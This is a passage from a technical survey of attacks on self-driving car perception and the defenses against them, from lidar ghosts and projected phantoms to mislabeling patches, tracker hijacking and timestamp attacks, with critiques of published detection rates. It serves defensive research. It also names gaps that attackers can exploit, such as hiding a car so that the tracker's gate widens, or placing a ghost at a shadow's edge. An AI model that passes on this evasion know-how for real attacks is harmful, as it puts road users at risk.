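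LIFE's object matching compares the objects detected by the camera and the lidar in the front view, much like the box check. Its corresponding point method picks out a small set of features in the camera images, computes their 3D positions and looks for lidar points in the same places. LIFE's sensor reliability evaluation uses machine learning to predict the data a sensor should record, then compares the prediction with what it recorded.

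These methods suit different attacks. If an attacker puts a ghost in an empty lane, object matching finds a lidar object with no matching camera object, but the corresponding point method may have nothing to test because asphalt offers few features. If the attacker instead erases a parked car from the point cloud, the car's edges and corners still appear in the camera images, and the corresponding point method can detect that the lidar has no points there. The prediction method should detect objects that suddenly appear or vanish.

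*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) rejects the prediction method as a defense because an attacker can keep up the attack from frame to frame. Once a ghost is in the recent data, predictions based on that data will include it.

Liu and Park tested LIFE on naive spoofing. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on lidar, notes that they did not analyze the full range of what a spoofer can do. Liu and Park acknowledge a common failure, which Hallyburton and colleagues quote: LIFE can't detect a fake object when most of the false points are behind or very near a real object that stands above the ground. Hallyburton and colleagues argue from LIFE's design that all three methods share this weakness, though they didn't run LIFE in their experiments.

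*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* independently tests LIFE's object matching. The paper concerns cars that share their lidar scans by radio, and an attacker who sends forged scans. The researchers rebuilt the matching and used it in simulated traffic to compare the received scans with the receiving car's own camera images. The rebuilt version had a true positive rate of about 80% and a false positive rate of 26%. Even if the 26% counts frames rather than objects, a lidar that scans 10 times per second would cause two or three false alarms every second.

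The researchers attribute the false alarms to detection errors. Object matching depends on two detectors, and an error in either can leave a real object unmatched, especially far away. The setting may also have added false alarms, because another car's lidar can measure objects that the local camera can't see. A vehicle that checks its own lidar against its own camera would avoid much of that problem but would still have the detection errors.

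CARLO, which checks for free space inside a detected object, did better on the same kind of forged scan, with a true positive rate of 77.7% and a false positive rate of 3.9%. But when the forged scans had no pulses passing through the ghost, CARLO did little better than guessing. That change alone would not help an attacker evade object matching, which doesn't depend on those pulses.

### Projected phantoms

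*Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi et al., 2020) describes the best-known attacks in the opposite direction, which use images to fool the camera of an advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS). Nassi and colleagues projected a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove a Tesla Model X toward it at 18 miles per hour. The car detected a person and braked to 14 miles per hour. In another test, a television screen standing in for a digital billboard played an advertisement in which a stop sign appeared for half a second. Tesla's Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road. A projected road sign also caused false notifications from the Mobileye 630, a camera system that warns drivers of hazards.

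A human driver can overlook a phantom sign that appears for half a second, but the software can detect it. When the researchers varied how long a phantom sign stayed visible, the Tesla detected every one that lasted more than 416 milliseconds.

The Tesla braked for the projected image even though its forward radar and ultrasonic sensors had no physical object to detect. Nassi and colleagues think such systems rely on the camera to avoid missing a real pedestrian. A second sensor offers no protection if the software acts on the camera's detection alone. The tests used hardware from 2020 or earlier and don't show how a current Tesla or Mobileye system would respond.

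As a defense, Nassi and colleagues built GhostBusters, which uses only the camera. It crops each road sign that a detector finds and passes it to four small neural networks:

| Network | What it examines | What can reveal a phantom |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The surroundings, with the sign itself masked out | A sign in the middle of the road or in the sky |
| Surface | The sign in full color | Bricks or leaves showing through |
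| Light | The brightness of the sign | More light than a real sign reflects |
| Depth | How the pixels move between frames as the car drives | Sign and background moving as one flat surface |

A fifth network combines their results, which helps when one clue is missing. For example, a projection on a smooth white wall may have a convincing surface, but it is still in an odd place and too bright.

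GhostBusters had a true positive rate of 0.994 per sign on its test set, compared with 0.976 for a single network trained for the same task. Neither produced any false positives. Across seven road sign detectors, GhostBusters cut the average attack success rate from about 90% to below 1%, and it took only 1.2 milliseconds per sign. Under eight digital attacks designed with full knowledge of the networks, the combined model stayed much more accurate than any of the four networks alone.

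The absence of false positives is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers set the threshold to produce it. Some of the 5,108 test images showed phantoms, but even if all had shown real signs, zero errors would be compatible with a false positive rate as high as about 1 in 1,700. The test images also came from the same two collections as the training images, one of real signs filmed at night and one of signs projected onto nine surfaces. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the method would work in daylight or on a sign shown on a screen like the one that stopped the Tesla.

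### What lidar would add

GhostBusters relies on appearance, which an attacker can improve with a better projector or a smoother surface. Lidar measures the shape of the road, which stays the same however good the projected image is.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a camera and a lidar are in the same place, 1.5 meters above the road. The camera records what looks like a child 1 meter tall and 10 meters away, filling rows 500 to 600 of the image. A lidar pulse aimed at row 550 would hit a real child half a meter above the road, and the lidar would measure 10 meters. If the child is a projection, the pulse continues to the road and the lidar measures 15 meters. A pulse aimed at the top of the projected child's head reaches the road at 30 meters, 20 meters farther than expected. Lidar easily detects differences this large. A simpler version of the check counts the points in the child's frustum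 that are above the road at about the right distance, which would be many for a real child and none for a projection.

The same reasoning applies to pictures painted on the road. *PHANTOM* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025) simulated distorted drawings that look like cars from the height and position of an approaching camera. Such a drawing covers the part of the road that a real object would hide, so its length follows the formula for a lidar shadow, with the camera's height in place of the lidar's. A drawing of the child above would be 20 meters long, from 10 to 30 meters ahead.

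In the simulation, the drawings fooled four camera detectors, all from 2020 or earlier, once the vehicle was within 6 to 10 meters. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in the best conditions. Unlike a projection, which needs darkness, the drawings worked in daylight. At 30 to 40 miles per hour, the vehicle had 0.4 to 0.6 seconds to react, enough for about four to six scans from a lidar that scans 10 times per second. Shuvo and Hossain did not include a lidar check, but lidar would measure the drawing as flat road at any distance where it gets enough echoes from the ground.

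A pedestrian projected onto a wall is harder to detect than one projected onto the road. The wall itself returns plenty of lidar points above the road, so software can't rely on counting them. It has to check whether their shape shows a person in front of the wall. That works at close range, where the points are dense enough to show the outline of a body.

Even shape helps little with road signs, because real signs are flat too. A digital billboard showing a stop sign is a solid panel at a plausible height beside the road, and lidar can measure it as easily as a real sign. Echo strength might distinguish the two, since road signs have reflective coatings and screens usually don't. Otherwise the vehicle has to rely on clues like those GhostBusters uses, or on a map of known signs.

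Lidar also provides little evidence about thin or distant objects. If a lidar's pulses are 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° apart vertically, the gaps between them at 80 meters are 28 centimeters wide and 56 centimeters high, so an adult returns only about five points. Beyond about 30 meters, a signpost 10 centimeters wide can fall between neighboring pulses. If the check flagged every camera object that had no matching lidar object, it would flag many real pedestrians at long range, and a vehicle that ignored flagged objects would drive toward them.

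A safer rule is to treat missing points as a contradiction only when a real object should have returned at least, say, 20 points. An adult returns about 20 points to this lidar at 40 meters, so the check couldn't dismiss a projected adult beyond that distance. At 50 kilometers per hour, a car that brakes hard can stop within about 25 meters, so it has time to wait for the lidar's evidence. At 120 kilometers per hour, it needs more than 100 meters, so it would have to start braking long before the lidar could show that the road was empty.

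## Can size, motion and behavior expose a wrong label?

An attacker can also change only the label that a vehicle's software gives a real object. For example, a screen on the back of a truck can display a pattern that makes a camera detector label the truck as a person, and an automated vehicle behind it on a highway may then brake hard. Comparing the camera with lidar may not expose the wrong label, because the truck returns plenty of lidar points at the right distance. Unless the lidar software also labels the object, the comparison only confirms that something solid is there.

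A truck with the wrong label is still the size of a truck and moves like one. Several defenses therefore compare an object's label with its track, the record of its position and speed over successive frames.

### A car labeled as a person

Suppose a car 1.8 meters wide and 1.5 meters tall is 20 meters ahead of the vehicle, and both are traveling at 30 miles per hour, or 13.4 meters per second. With the camera from the earlier examples, the car's box is 90 pixels wide and 75 pixels tall. An adult at that distance would have a box about 25 pixels wide and 85 pixels tall, so the shape of the car's box contradicts the label "person".

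An attacker who expects this check can design the pattern so that the detector also draws a narrower box, say 25 by 75 pixels. That shape fits a short person, but the object's speed can still reveal the wrong label. The vehicle covers 13.4 meters in one second, so if a person were standing in the road, the distance would shrink from 20 meters to 6.6 and the box would grow from 75 pixels tall to 227. If the box stays at 75 pixels, the supposed person would have to be moving at 13.4 meters per second, faster than any sprinter on record.

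The software can detect the speed contradiction only if it has its own vehicle's speed, because a box of constant size could also be a pedestrian standing in front of a stopped vehicle. If both vehicles are moving at 2 miles per hour, there is no contradiction, since people walk that fast.

### PercepGuard: predicting the label from the track

Man, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, automated this comparison in a system called PercepGuard. It describes each box by four numbers, the position of its center (x, y), its height and its width, and feeds them to a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of the track:

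g_i = R(b_i, g_(i−1))

Here b_i is the box in frame i, g_i is the summary after that frame, and R is the function the network learned in training. A final layer turns the summary into a probability for each class. If the most probable class differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

Besides shape and speed, the network can learn how objects move across the image. In dashcam videos, a car ahead tends to stay near the center, while a pedestrian on the sidewalk starts near the center and drifts to the side as the vehicle approaches. These patterns depend on the recording location. The training data came from the United States, where pedestrians appear more often on the right, so Man and colleagues advise against using the network in the United Kingdom without adjusting it.

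The main dataset was BDD100K, with 1,400 training videos and 200 test videos. The researchers took about 5,000 cars, trucks, buses, bikes and pedestrians from it. PercepGuard needed about five frames to classify a track reliably, which would take 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second. The BDD100K videos have only 5 frames per second, so five frames span 0.8 seconds and show much more motion.

BDD100K provided only boxes for these tests, so to add speed, the researchers recorded 1,000 videos in the driving simulator Carla and gave the network the vehicle's own velocity and each object's relative velocity. They simulated attackers who tried to get cars labeled as people. The table shows results for patterns of 60 by 60 pixels in a 416-by-416 image, except where the attacker could alter a larger area.

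| Evidence PercepGuard used | Attacker | True positive rate per mislabeled object |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes only (BDD100K) | Unaware of the defense | 100% |
| Boxes only (BDD100K) | Adaptive | 85.7% |
| Boxes only (BDD100K) | Adaptive, can alter over half the image | 42.4% |
| Boxes and speeds (Carla) | Adaptive | 99.4% |
| Boxes and speeds (Carla) | Adaptive, can alter a large part of the image | 96.9% |
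| Boxes and speeds (Carla) | Adaptive, also falsifies lidar | 97.9% |
| Boxes and speeds (Carla) | Adaptive, also falsifies the vehicle's speed sensor | 85.3% |
| Boxes and speeds (Carla) | Adaptive, falsifies all three sensors | 72.7% |

The vehicle's own speed matters more than the relative speed from lidar, because the network can partly infer relative speed from how fast a box grows. The vehicle's own speed is also harder to falsify. According to Man and colleagues, spoofing a wheel speed sensor requires equipment within a few centimeters of it.

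The paper's abstract gives a false positive rate of 5% and a true positive rate of 99% against adaptive attacks, but these figures come from different datasets. The 5% is from BDD100K, where PercepGuard caught about 86% of the adaptive attacks that used the largest patterns. The 99% is from Carla, where the false positive rate was 8%. Even at 5% per object, an average nuScenes frame would have a 75% chance of at least one false alarm, by the same calculation used earlier for the 1% rate.

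For physical tests, the researchers mounted a 40-inch screen on a pickup truck and followed it in a car with a dashcam. In other runs, a projector in the following car cast the pattern onto the truck. Using the car's speed, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks (96%). With so few attacks, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 85%. The vehicles were moving at only 2 miles per hour in both missed attacks. The tests took place in a parking garage and on a campus street, so they don't cover highway speeds, where a wrong label is most dangerous but also easiest to contradict.

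The physical patterns also made the detector's boxes jump around more than in simulation, which helped PercepGuard. The researchers estimated that matching the largest simulated pattern at 5 meters would take a screen of at least 120 inches.

### PhySense: combining several cues

PercepGuard reduces an object to a moving rectangle. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PhySense*, added evidence about what fills the rectangle and what happens around it. Their system first uses a neural network to estimate a 3D box for each object from the camera image, then examines four cues:

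- **Size.** PhySense looks up how often objects of each class have a given length, width or height. If 900 of 1,000 objects between 1.7 and 1.9 meters wide in the reference data are cars, that width gives a probability of 0.9 for "car".
- **Texture.** It samples eight small regions of the object and classifies their surface patterns, since a sticker rarely covers all the metal of a car or all the clothing of a pedestrian.
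- **Behavior.** A second network classifies movements such as turning or changing lanes, and simple physical rules discard impossible answers.
- **Interactions.** Rules identify 25 kinds of interaction between road users, such as a vehicle yielding to a cyclist.

The behavior of nearby drivers can help expose a wrong label because they respond to the real object. If an attacker tricks the camera software into labeling a car as a person, the driver behind that car still matches its speed and keeps a following distance.

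PhySense treats the scene as a graph, with a node for each object and a line between any two that interact. It then looks for the set of labels with the highest total score:

score = Σ over objects (size and texture probabilities + weighted behavior probabilities) + Σ over interacting pairs (weight for that pair of labels)

PhySense learns the weights from labeled scenes. If its best label for an object differs from the detector's, it raises an alarm and proposes its own label as a correction. To save time, it reuses labels that it and the detector agreed on in earlier frames.

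Yu and colleagues tested PhySense on short clips of individual objects with simulated patches and projections. These are the results for the larger patches:

| Dataset | Clips | Attacks detected | Labels corrected | False positive rate per clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 21,763 | 99.7% | 98.3% | 5.1% |
| KITTI | 5,212 | 100% | 99.99% | 0.0% |
| Carla | 26,854 | 99.9% | 98.9% | 5.1% |

Most errors were mix-ups between cars and trucks, which rarely change how a vehicle should drive. However, the paper reports a false negative rate of 5.4% for nuScenes, which is hard to reconcile with a detection rate of 99.7%. The researchers used only clips in which the detector had labeled the object correctly before the attack, but on the road, the detector's ordinary mistakes would set off alarms too.

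Removing one cue at a time and retraining the system lowered the share of corrected labels from 98.3% to 70.2% without size, 83.3% without behavior, 87.0% without texture and 88.6% without interactions. Size was therefore the most valuable cue, but no single cue explained the full result.

PhySense took 37 milliseconds on average on a powerful desktop computer. At 30 miles per hour, a vehicle travels half a meter in that time. In a simulator, the delay changed the vehicle's path by less than 3 centimeters on average.

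The researchers also drove a Tesla Model 3 for 8.6 hours around parking lots, residential areas and main roads, recording a small car and an SUV that carried printed patches, screens or projected patterns. They analyzed the Tesla's camera recordings afterward, so PhySense never controlled the car. PhySense corrected slightly fewer labels than on the datasets, mainly because passing objects blocked the view. The screens and projections often failed to fool the detector in daylight, so they tested those attacks in the dark or indoors.

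Yu and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks. One disrupted the texture and behavior cues, and 12% of its patterns got past PhySense at least once. Another used PhySense's final output as feedback and had a 7% success rate. The third, designed to exploit labels carried over from earlier frames, never succeeded. Few patterns worked in physical tests. But the attacker had to find patterns by trial and error, because parts of PhySense don't allow the direct calculation that attackers normally use. The researchers concede that more computing time could produce better attacks. The most targeted attack also didn't alter the size cue, which PhySense depends on most.

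### Using jitter as evidence

A printed pattern fools a detector better in some frames than in others. As the angle and lighting change, the detector's bounding box may jump or briefly disappear. Tracking software normally smooths out this jitter, but *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (Liu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses it to detect attacks.

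Their defense, published in January 2026, processes appearance and motion in two connected streams. The motion stream receives an object's position, size, velocity and acceleration, and separates slow trends from rapid fluctuations. Each stream then outputs a probability for every class, and the defense measures their disagreement, E:

E = Σ over classes (P_motion − P_appearance) · ln(P_motion / P_appearance)

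Suppose "car" and "person" are the only classes. If motion gives 80% for "car" and appearance gives 60%, E is 0.196, just under the threshold of 0.2. If motion gives 90% for "car" and appearance gives 10%, E is 3.5, which is above the threshold, so the defense replaces the detector's label with the motion stream's label.

On nuScenes with large printed patches, the defense detected 93.5% of wrong labels and corrected 92.1%, with a false positive rate of 4.1%. It took 19 milliseconds per frame, less than half the time PhySense took on the same test. It missed 3.5% of attacks when it used rapid fluctuations as evidence and 11.0% when it did not. The defense did worse against small projected patterns. On BDD100K, it corrected 75.8% of the labels they changed, with a false positive rate of 12.5%.

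The researchers also gave an adaptive attacker full knowledge of the defense, including how each change to the pattern would affect E. That attacker reduced the share of corrected labels on nuScenes to 72.4%. This figure doesn't show whether the defense is more or less robust than PhySense, whose result against adaptive attacks looks better but came from tests with a weaker attacker.

Both teams also tested earlier defenses, which did worse than in their original papers. PercepGuard had a false positive rate of 23.3% in tests by Yu and colleagues and 23.6% in tests by Liu, Nie and colleagues. Liu, Nie and colleagues also tested PhySense, which detected 91.5% of attacks with a false positive rate of 8.8%. Yu and colleagues trained PercepGuard on boxes that attacks had distorted, which may have biased it toward vehicles. It often classified pedestrians and cyclists as vehicles, and a system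 that automatically accepted its labels as corrections could be more dangerous than the attack. Man and colleagues recommend sending the alarm to the planning software instead of telling the vehicle to ignore the object.

### How much size, speed and acceleration can prove

An object moving at 60 miles per hour isn't a pedestrian, but one moving at 3 miles per hour could be a pedestrian, a cyclist or a car in a traffic jam. Highway speed is therefore much stronger evidence against the label "person" than any speed is against "car". An object can be either too large or too small for its label, but size is less useful for telling cars from small trucks because their sizes overlap.

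Size estimates from a camera also depend on distance, and an error in distance causes the same percentage error in width. In long-range tests by Schwarzkopf and colleagues, one network's distance estimates were off by an average of 52%. If software underestimated the distance to a truck 2.5 meters wide by that much, the truck would seem to be 1.2 meters wide, narrower than a normal car.

Errors in position have a larger effect on speed and an even larger one on acceleration. With r frames per second and three successive positions p₀, p₁ and p₂, the usual estimates are

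speed = r · (p₂ − p₁)  
acceleration = r² · (p₂ − 2p₁ + p₀)

At 10 frames per second, an error of 10 centimeters in the latest position changes the calculated speed by 1 meter per second and the calculated acceleration by 10 meters per second squared, about as much as emergency braking. Averaging over more frames reduces the error but delays the alarm. Real maneuvers can also raise suspicion, as in one example from Liu, Nie and colleagues where a car's sharp braking briefly raised E to the alarm threshold. Pedestrians and bicycles move less steadily than buses and trucks, so their normal scores overlap more with those of attacked objects.

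PhySense estimates size and motion from the same camera image that the attacker has altered, so they are not fully independent of the attack either. Lidar could measure them separately, but when Yu and colleagues tried a lidar detector, accuracy fell to 85.6% because the detector sometimes missed objects.

### Attacks that leave no contradiction

A parked car labeled as a standing person isn't moving, which fits the label, so only its size and appearance can expose the error. Even size and appearance may not expose a mislabeled road sign. A stop sign and a speed limit sign are about the same size and neither moves, and PercepGuard's Carla version puts all traffic signs in one class. These checks therefore offer little protection against stickers that cause one sign to be labeled as another.

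Objects that appear briefly are also difficult. A child who steps out from behind a van may be visible for only a few frames before the vehicle has to brake, too few to establish a pattern of movement. (How long an object has existed can be evidence in its own right.)

Other attacks keep the label correct and change the object's apparent motion. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that shifts an object's boxes slightly to make the vehicle predict the wrong path for it. PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 attacked scenes, because a car that seems to drift a little still looks and moves like a car. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), a fixed camouflage pattern shifts the detected 3D box smoothly as the viewing angle changes. In simulation, this false motion made an automated vehicle brake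 unnecessarily.

Checking more details makes plausible motion harder to fake. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) checks an object's parts as well as its overall track, and reports that adaptive attacks need perturbations 30 times stronger than in earlier work. But *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can account for such details. It optimizes a pattern printed on an umbrella to mislead drones that follow people, while keeping the bounding-box shape, body pose and movement plausible. A ghost car that moves at a steady 30 miles per hour in its lane would also match its label, even though no car is there.

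## How much does persistence over time prove?

A spoofed car can have a realistic size and speed but appear somewhere a real car could not have reached since the last scan. A real car enters a lidar's view from beyond its range, from the edge of its field of view, or from behind something that blocked the laser pulses, and then moves continuously. At 30 meters per second, it moves about 3 meters between scans if the lidar scans 10 times per second. An attacker who switches on a spoofing laser can make a car appear in an open lane where the previous scan recorded bare road. If the nearest place out of the lidar's view is 20 meters away, a real car would have had to travel at 200 meters per second to get there between scans.

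### Comparing detections with predictions

3D-TC2, a check proposed in 2021, tests whether a detected object is consistent with recent frames. It converts past point clouds into 2D images, uses them to predict how objects will move, and compares the prediction with the boxes a 3D detector draws in the new frame. A box where 3D-TC2 predicted no object suggests spoofing.

*ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) compared 3D-TC2 and the free-space check CARLO with its own system. It used nuScenes recordings to which 3D-TC2's designers had added dense ghosts of up to 200 points. All rates in the table are per frame.

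| Check | False positive rate | True positive rate, fake car | Fake cyclist | Fake pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | 47.2% | 48.0% | 49.4% | 48.0% |
| 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 20.7% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 56.9% |
| 3D-TC2 with SECOND | 19.6% | 98.3% | 45.8% | 47.5% |
| ADoPT | 4.5% | 97.2% | 98.3% | 95.2% |

CARLO flagged clean and attacked frames about equally often, so its alarms were almost useless for telling them apart. Counting by frame makes CARLO look especially bad, because one wrongly flagged vehicle flags the whole frame.

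3D-TC2 caught fake cars about as often as its designers had reported, whether the object detector was PointPillars or SECOND. For fake cyclists, its true positive rate was 95.0% with PointPillars and 45.8% with SECOND. Both tests used the same check and the same attack, so the difference came from the bounding boxes the detectors produced.

Cho and colleagues distrust boxes because a detector works from a limited set of points measured from one viewpoint, and it often draws a loose box or none at all, especially for small or distant objects. If it puts a real pedestrian's box a meter too far to the left, the box may no longer match the prediction, and 3D-TC2 raises a false alarm. If it draws no box around a fake pedestrian, 3D-TC2 has nothing to test. Counting this second case against 3D-TC2 understates its performance, though, because a fake pedestrian that the detector never reports won't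 make the vehicle brake.

### ADoPT: following points instead of boxes

ADoPT works on the points directly. It first estimates scene flow, the 3D movement of each point from one frame to the next, by searching for the movements that minimize

L = α · L_chamfer + β · L_coherence

L_chamfer measures how well the shifted points fit the next frame by adding up the squared distance from each point in either set to its nearest neighbor in the other. L_coherence grows when points in the same cluster move differently, because the parts of a solid object should move together. Cho and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 2. Without the coherence term, fake points in the new frame tend to pull the estimated positions of real points toward them.

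ADoPT then shifts the points from the last 10 frames, about one second of driving, to where they should be when the new frame arrives. It overlays the new frame on these predicted points and groups neighboring points into clusters. A parked car's new points land among its predicted ones, so the software discards that cluster. A ghost that was absent a tenth of a second earlier forms a cluster of only new points.

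ADoPT computes a score from the remaining clusters, which averaged 4.31 in clean frames and 35.34 in attacked ones, with the alarm threshold at 15. The Chamfer distance alone averaged 0.11 and 0.13 respectively, too close to be useful. Accuracy was nearly constant for histories of 2 to 15 frames and fell for longer ones.

The researchers also tested sparse ghost cars of up to 64 points in 355 frames. ADoPT had a true positive rate of 85.4% and a false positive rate of 9.3%, which the paper summarizes as over 85% and under 10%. 3D-TC2 with SECOND caught about 84% of the same ghosts but flagged 16.3% of clean frames, so ADoPT's advantage here was mainly fewer false alarms. Sparse ghosts are less of a threat, since they fool detectors less than 21% of the time.

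These rates are probably optimistic, because Cho and colleagues tuned the clustering separately for each attack and chose the settings that gave the best results. A cluster needed at least 17 points for dense ghosts but only 9 for sparse ones, where the gaps between points could also be three times as wide. A vehicle can't know in advance which kind of ghost it will meet. Based on the published rates, running both settings would flag between 9.3% and 13.8% of clean frames. Even a rate of 4.5% means a false alarm about every two seconds at 10 frames per second.

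ADoPT is also slow. Each check took 2.1 seconds on a server with a 2018 graphics card, and a car at 25 meters per second travels more than 50 meters in that time. Merging nearby points cut the time to 0.7 seconds but reduced accuracy to about 87% of its original level.

Most of the ghosts ADoPT missed were touching a real object, so the two formed one cluster that already had a history. Cho and colleagues consider this fairly harmless, since the vehicle has to avoid the real object anyway. Their argument works for a ghost stuck to the back of a car ahead, but is less convincing for one that touches a parked car and sticks out into a lane where the vehicle would otherwise have room to pass.

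### Objects that vanish or change their label

Past observations can also expose an attack that makes a known object disappear. In *PhyScout*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024) proposed detecting sensor spoofing in real time by checking for consistency across space and time. Three of them, Xu, Deng and Zhang, developed the idea further for robots as well as cars in *Detecting Perception-based Attacks using Visual Odometry*. It uses a technique by which robots work out their own movement from a camera.

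The software picks out keypoints, small image features such as corners and edges that are easy to find again in the next frame. It calculates their 3D positions from where they appear in successive frames, then predicts which pixels they should land on next. To check a detected object, it uses only the keypoints inside the object's box and accounts for the object's own motion. If a car's box disappears from the detector's output but the corners of its license plate and rear window still appear where predicted, the car is evidently still there, so the software reports a hiding attack. If the box remains but its label changes from "car" to "bird" while the keypoints still move as predicted, the software reports that the label is wrong.

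The same comparison over the whole image can reveal false data about the vehicle's own movement. When the researchers falsified the vehicle's position estimate in the Carla simulator, the error between predicted and observed keypoints rose to 132, above the alarm threshold of 40.

In clear conditions, the method detected 99.5% of simulated attacks, within 64 to 82 milliseconds depending on the attack type. In fog it detected none, because the keypoints became unreliable and the detector's boxes flickered. It also raised false alarms on highways, where speed left fewer stable keypoints to match. Xu and colleagues give no false positive rate for either setting, which makes the 99.5% hard to interpret. They simulated the attacks by altering data inside the driving software. They also tried printed patches on a small wheeled robot, and the method detected those.

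The method depends on the detector first recognizing an object correctly. If an attacker hides a pedestrian from the moment the pedestrian comes into view, the method has no earlier box to predict from. If the detector labels a car as a bird from the start, there is no change of label to detect. The object rules, as defined, also cover only hidden and mislabeled objects, not ghosts.

### What a tracker accepts as the same object

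Most automated vehicles already keep a history of each object in their tracking software. For every track, the tracker (often a Kalman filter, which weighs predictions against measurements according to their uncertainty) predicts the object's next position. A new measurement joins the track only if it falls inside a gate, a region around that prediction. For a position on the road with independent errors in two directions, the test is

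d² = (Δx / σ_x)² + (Δy / σ_y)² ≤ 9.21

Here Δx and Δy are the differences between the measured and predicted positions. Each σ combines the uncertainty of the prediction with that of the measurement:

σ² = σ_prediction² + σ_measurement²

If the errors follow a normal distribution, a limit of 9.21 accepts 99% of genuine measurements.

Suppose the prediction is uncertain by 0.3 meters and the measurement by 0.4 meters in both directions. Then σ is 0.5 meters and the gate is a circle with a radius of about 1.5 meters. A measurement 1 meter from the prediction has a d² of 4 and joins the track, while one 6 meters away has a d² of 144 and falls outside the gate.

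When a measurement fits no existing track, the tracker usually starts a tentative one and confirms it if later measurements fall inside the new track's gate. Gating prevents a ghost from taking over a real car's track with one sudden jump, but a ghost that keeps appearing can get its own track.

The gate also widens when measurements are missing, because the prediction becomes less certain. If the prediction's uncertainty grows from 0.3 to 1.2 meters, the gate's radius grows from 1.5 to 3.8 meters, enough to reach into the next lane. An attacker who briefly hides a car can then get the tracker to accept a false measurement that it would have rejected a few frames earlier. Small errors can pass the gate even when no measurements are missing. In tracker hijacking, an attack covered in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker shifts an object's detected position in the same direction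 for a few frames, and the tracker continues along the false path.

Trackers make some attacks harder and others easier. As Zhang and colleagues explain, a tracker corrects brief faults and tolerates an occasional missed detection, so an attacker who wants to hide a car has to prevent its detection in frame after frame. But the same tolerance can help a spoofing attack by keeping a fake object's track continuous through frames in which the spoofing fails.

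A track also lets an attacker use a ghost that is farther from the vehicle. Creating a ghost within 5 meters of a modern lidar is difficult, but a moving ghost at medium range may be enough to cause hard braking if the vehicle's software predicts from the track that the ghost is about to cut in.

### The price of waiting

The simplest way to use persistence is for the vehicle to wait until several frames in a row agree before it brakes for an object or sounds an alarm about one. If each frame has a probability p of a false flag and the errors are independent, the probability that k given frames are all wrong is p^k.

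A check that wrongly flags 5% of frames raises 1,800 false flags per hour at 10 frames per second. Requiring five flagged frames in a row would lower the probability of a false alarm to 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million, which is one false alarm in roughly 90 hours of driving.

But errors in successive frames usually have the same cause. A branch that hangs into a car's lidar shadow is still there a tenth of a second later, and so is a calibration error or a patch of glare. Suppose that after one false flag, the next frame is also wrong with probability q. Then the formula becomes

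P(k false flags in a row) = p · q^(k−1)

If q is 80%, requiring five wrong frames in a row lowers the rate from 5% to 2%. That is still about 740 sets of five wrong frames per hour, though many overlap and belong to the same incident. Cho and colleagues report ADoPT's error rate per frame but not how often successive frames are wrong together, so their figures aren't enough to calculate how much waiting would help.

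Waiting for several flagged frames before raising an alarm also means missing more attacks. If a check catches 85.4% of attacked frames and its misses are independent, it flags five in a row only 45% of the time. It would flag at least three of the five 97.5% of the time. Such rules pose an additional problem for ADoPT, because a ghost object that was new in the first frame has a history by the second.

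The delay also lengthens the distance a car needs to stop. Five frames at 10 frames per second take half a second, in which a car at 25 meters per second travels 12.5 meters. If the car brakes at once at 8 meters per second squared, it can just stop for a stationary obstacle 39 meters away. If it waits half a second first, it hits the obstacle at 14 meters per second, or about 50 kilometers per hour. Uber had built a one-second delay of this kind into the test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

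Requiring an object to persist for half a second doesn't even exclude every brief attack. In tests by Nassi and colleagues, a Tesla stopped for a stop sign that was on a screen for about half a second.

### Real objects that appear suddenly

A child who steps out from behind a parked van has no history in the lidar data, just like a ghost. Suppose the child appears 15 meters ahead of a car traveling at 30 miles per hour, or 13.4 meters per second. With the same braking as before, the car needs 11.2 meters to stop. If it waits two frames before braking, it stops about a meter short of the child, but if it waits five, it hits the child at 15 miles per hour.

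ADoPT could flag this child as soon as the visible part of the body returns enough points to form a cluster separate from the van. One flagged frame would do little damage, because the child would have a history by the next frame. However, Cho and colleagues suggest countering longer attacks by deleting flagged points immediately, so that each new frame is compared with a clean history. The child's points would then never enter the history, and the software could delete the child again in every frame. The suggestion only makes sense if the software has a separate way to recognize real objects that have just come into view.

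One check is where an object first appears. A child can emerge only from an area the lidar couldn't measure, which here is the van's lidar shadow. Someone running at 4 meters per second moves 40 centimeters between scans, so a real child should first appear within about 40 centimeters of the shadow's edge. More of the body should become visible as the child comes out. A pedestrian who appears complete in the middle of an open lane, 5 meters from the nearest shadow, would have had to run at 50 meters per second to get there between scans.

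Software that checks whether an object could have reached its position is therefore less likely to reject a child than software that checks only whether the object was there before. It still has to allow for people and animals that the lidar measured too sparsely to notice in earlier scans. An attacker could also exploit this check by placing a ghost pedestrian at the edge of a parked van's shadow and moving it into the road at walking speed.

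## Can a network learn to recognize sensor mismatch?

An attacker with access to a vehicle's internal network can feed the vehicle's software genuine but slightly old lidar scans. Every object in such a scan was there a moment ago, has a proper lidar shadow and moves plausibly from one scan to the next, so checks on shadows and tracks don't detect the attack. The scan conflicts only with the current camera image, in which everything has moved slightly. A rule to catch this mismatch is hard to write because the mismatch affects the whole scene and no single object is far out of place. Several research groups have instead trained neural networks to detect whether two pieces of sensor data match.

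### What a short delay does

Fusion software has to decide which image to pair with which lidar scan before it can combine them. It usually keeps a queue of recent messages from each sensor and pairs those with the closest timestamps. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called DejaVu that exploits this reliance on timestamps. The attacker can use a compromised onboard computer to forge timestamps, disturb the protocol that synchronizes the vehicle's clocks, or record lidar scans and resend them with new timestamps.

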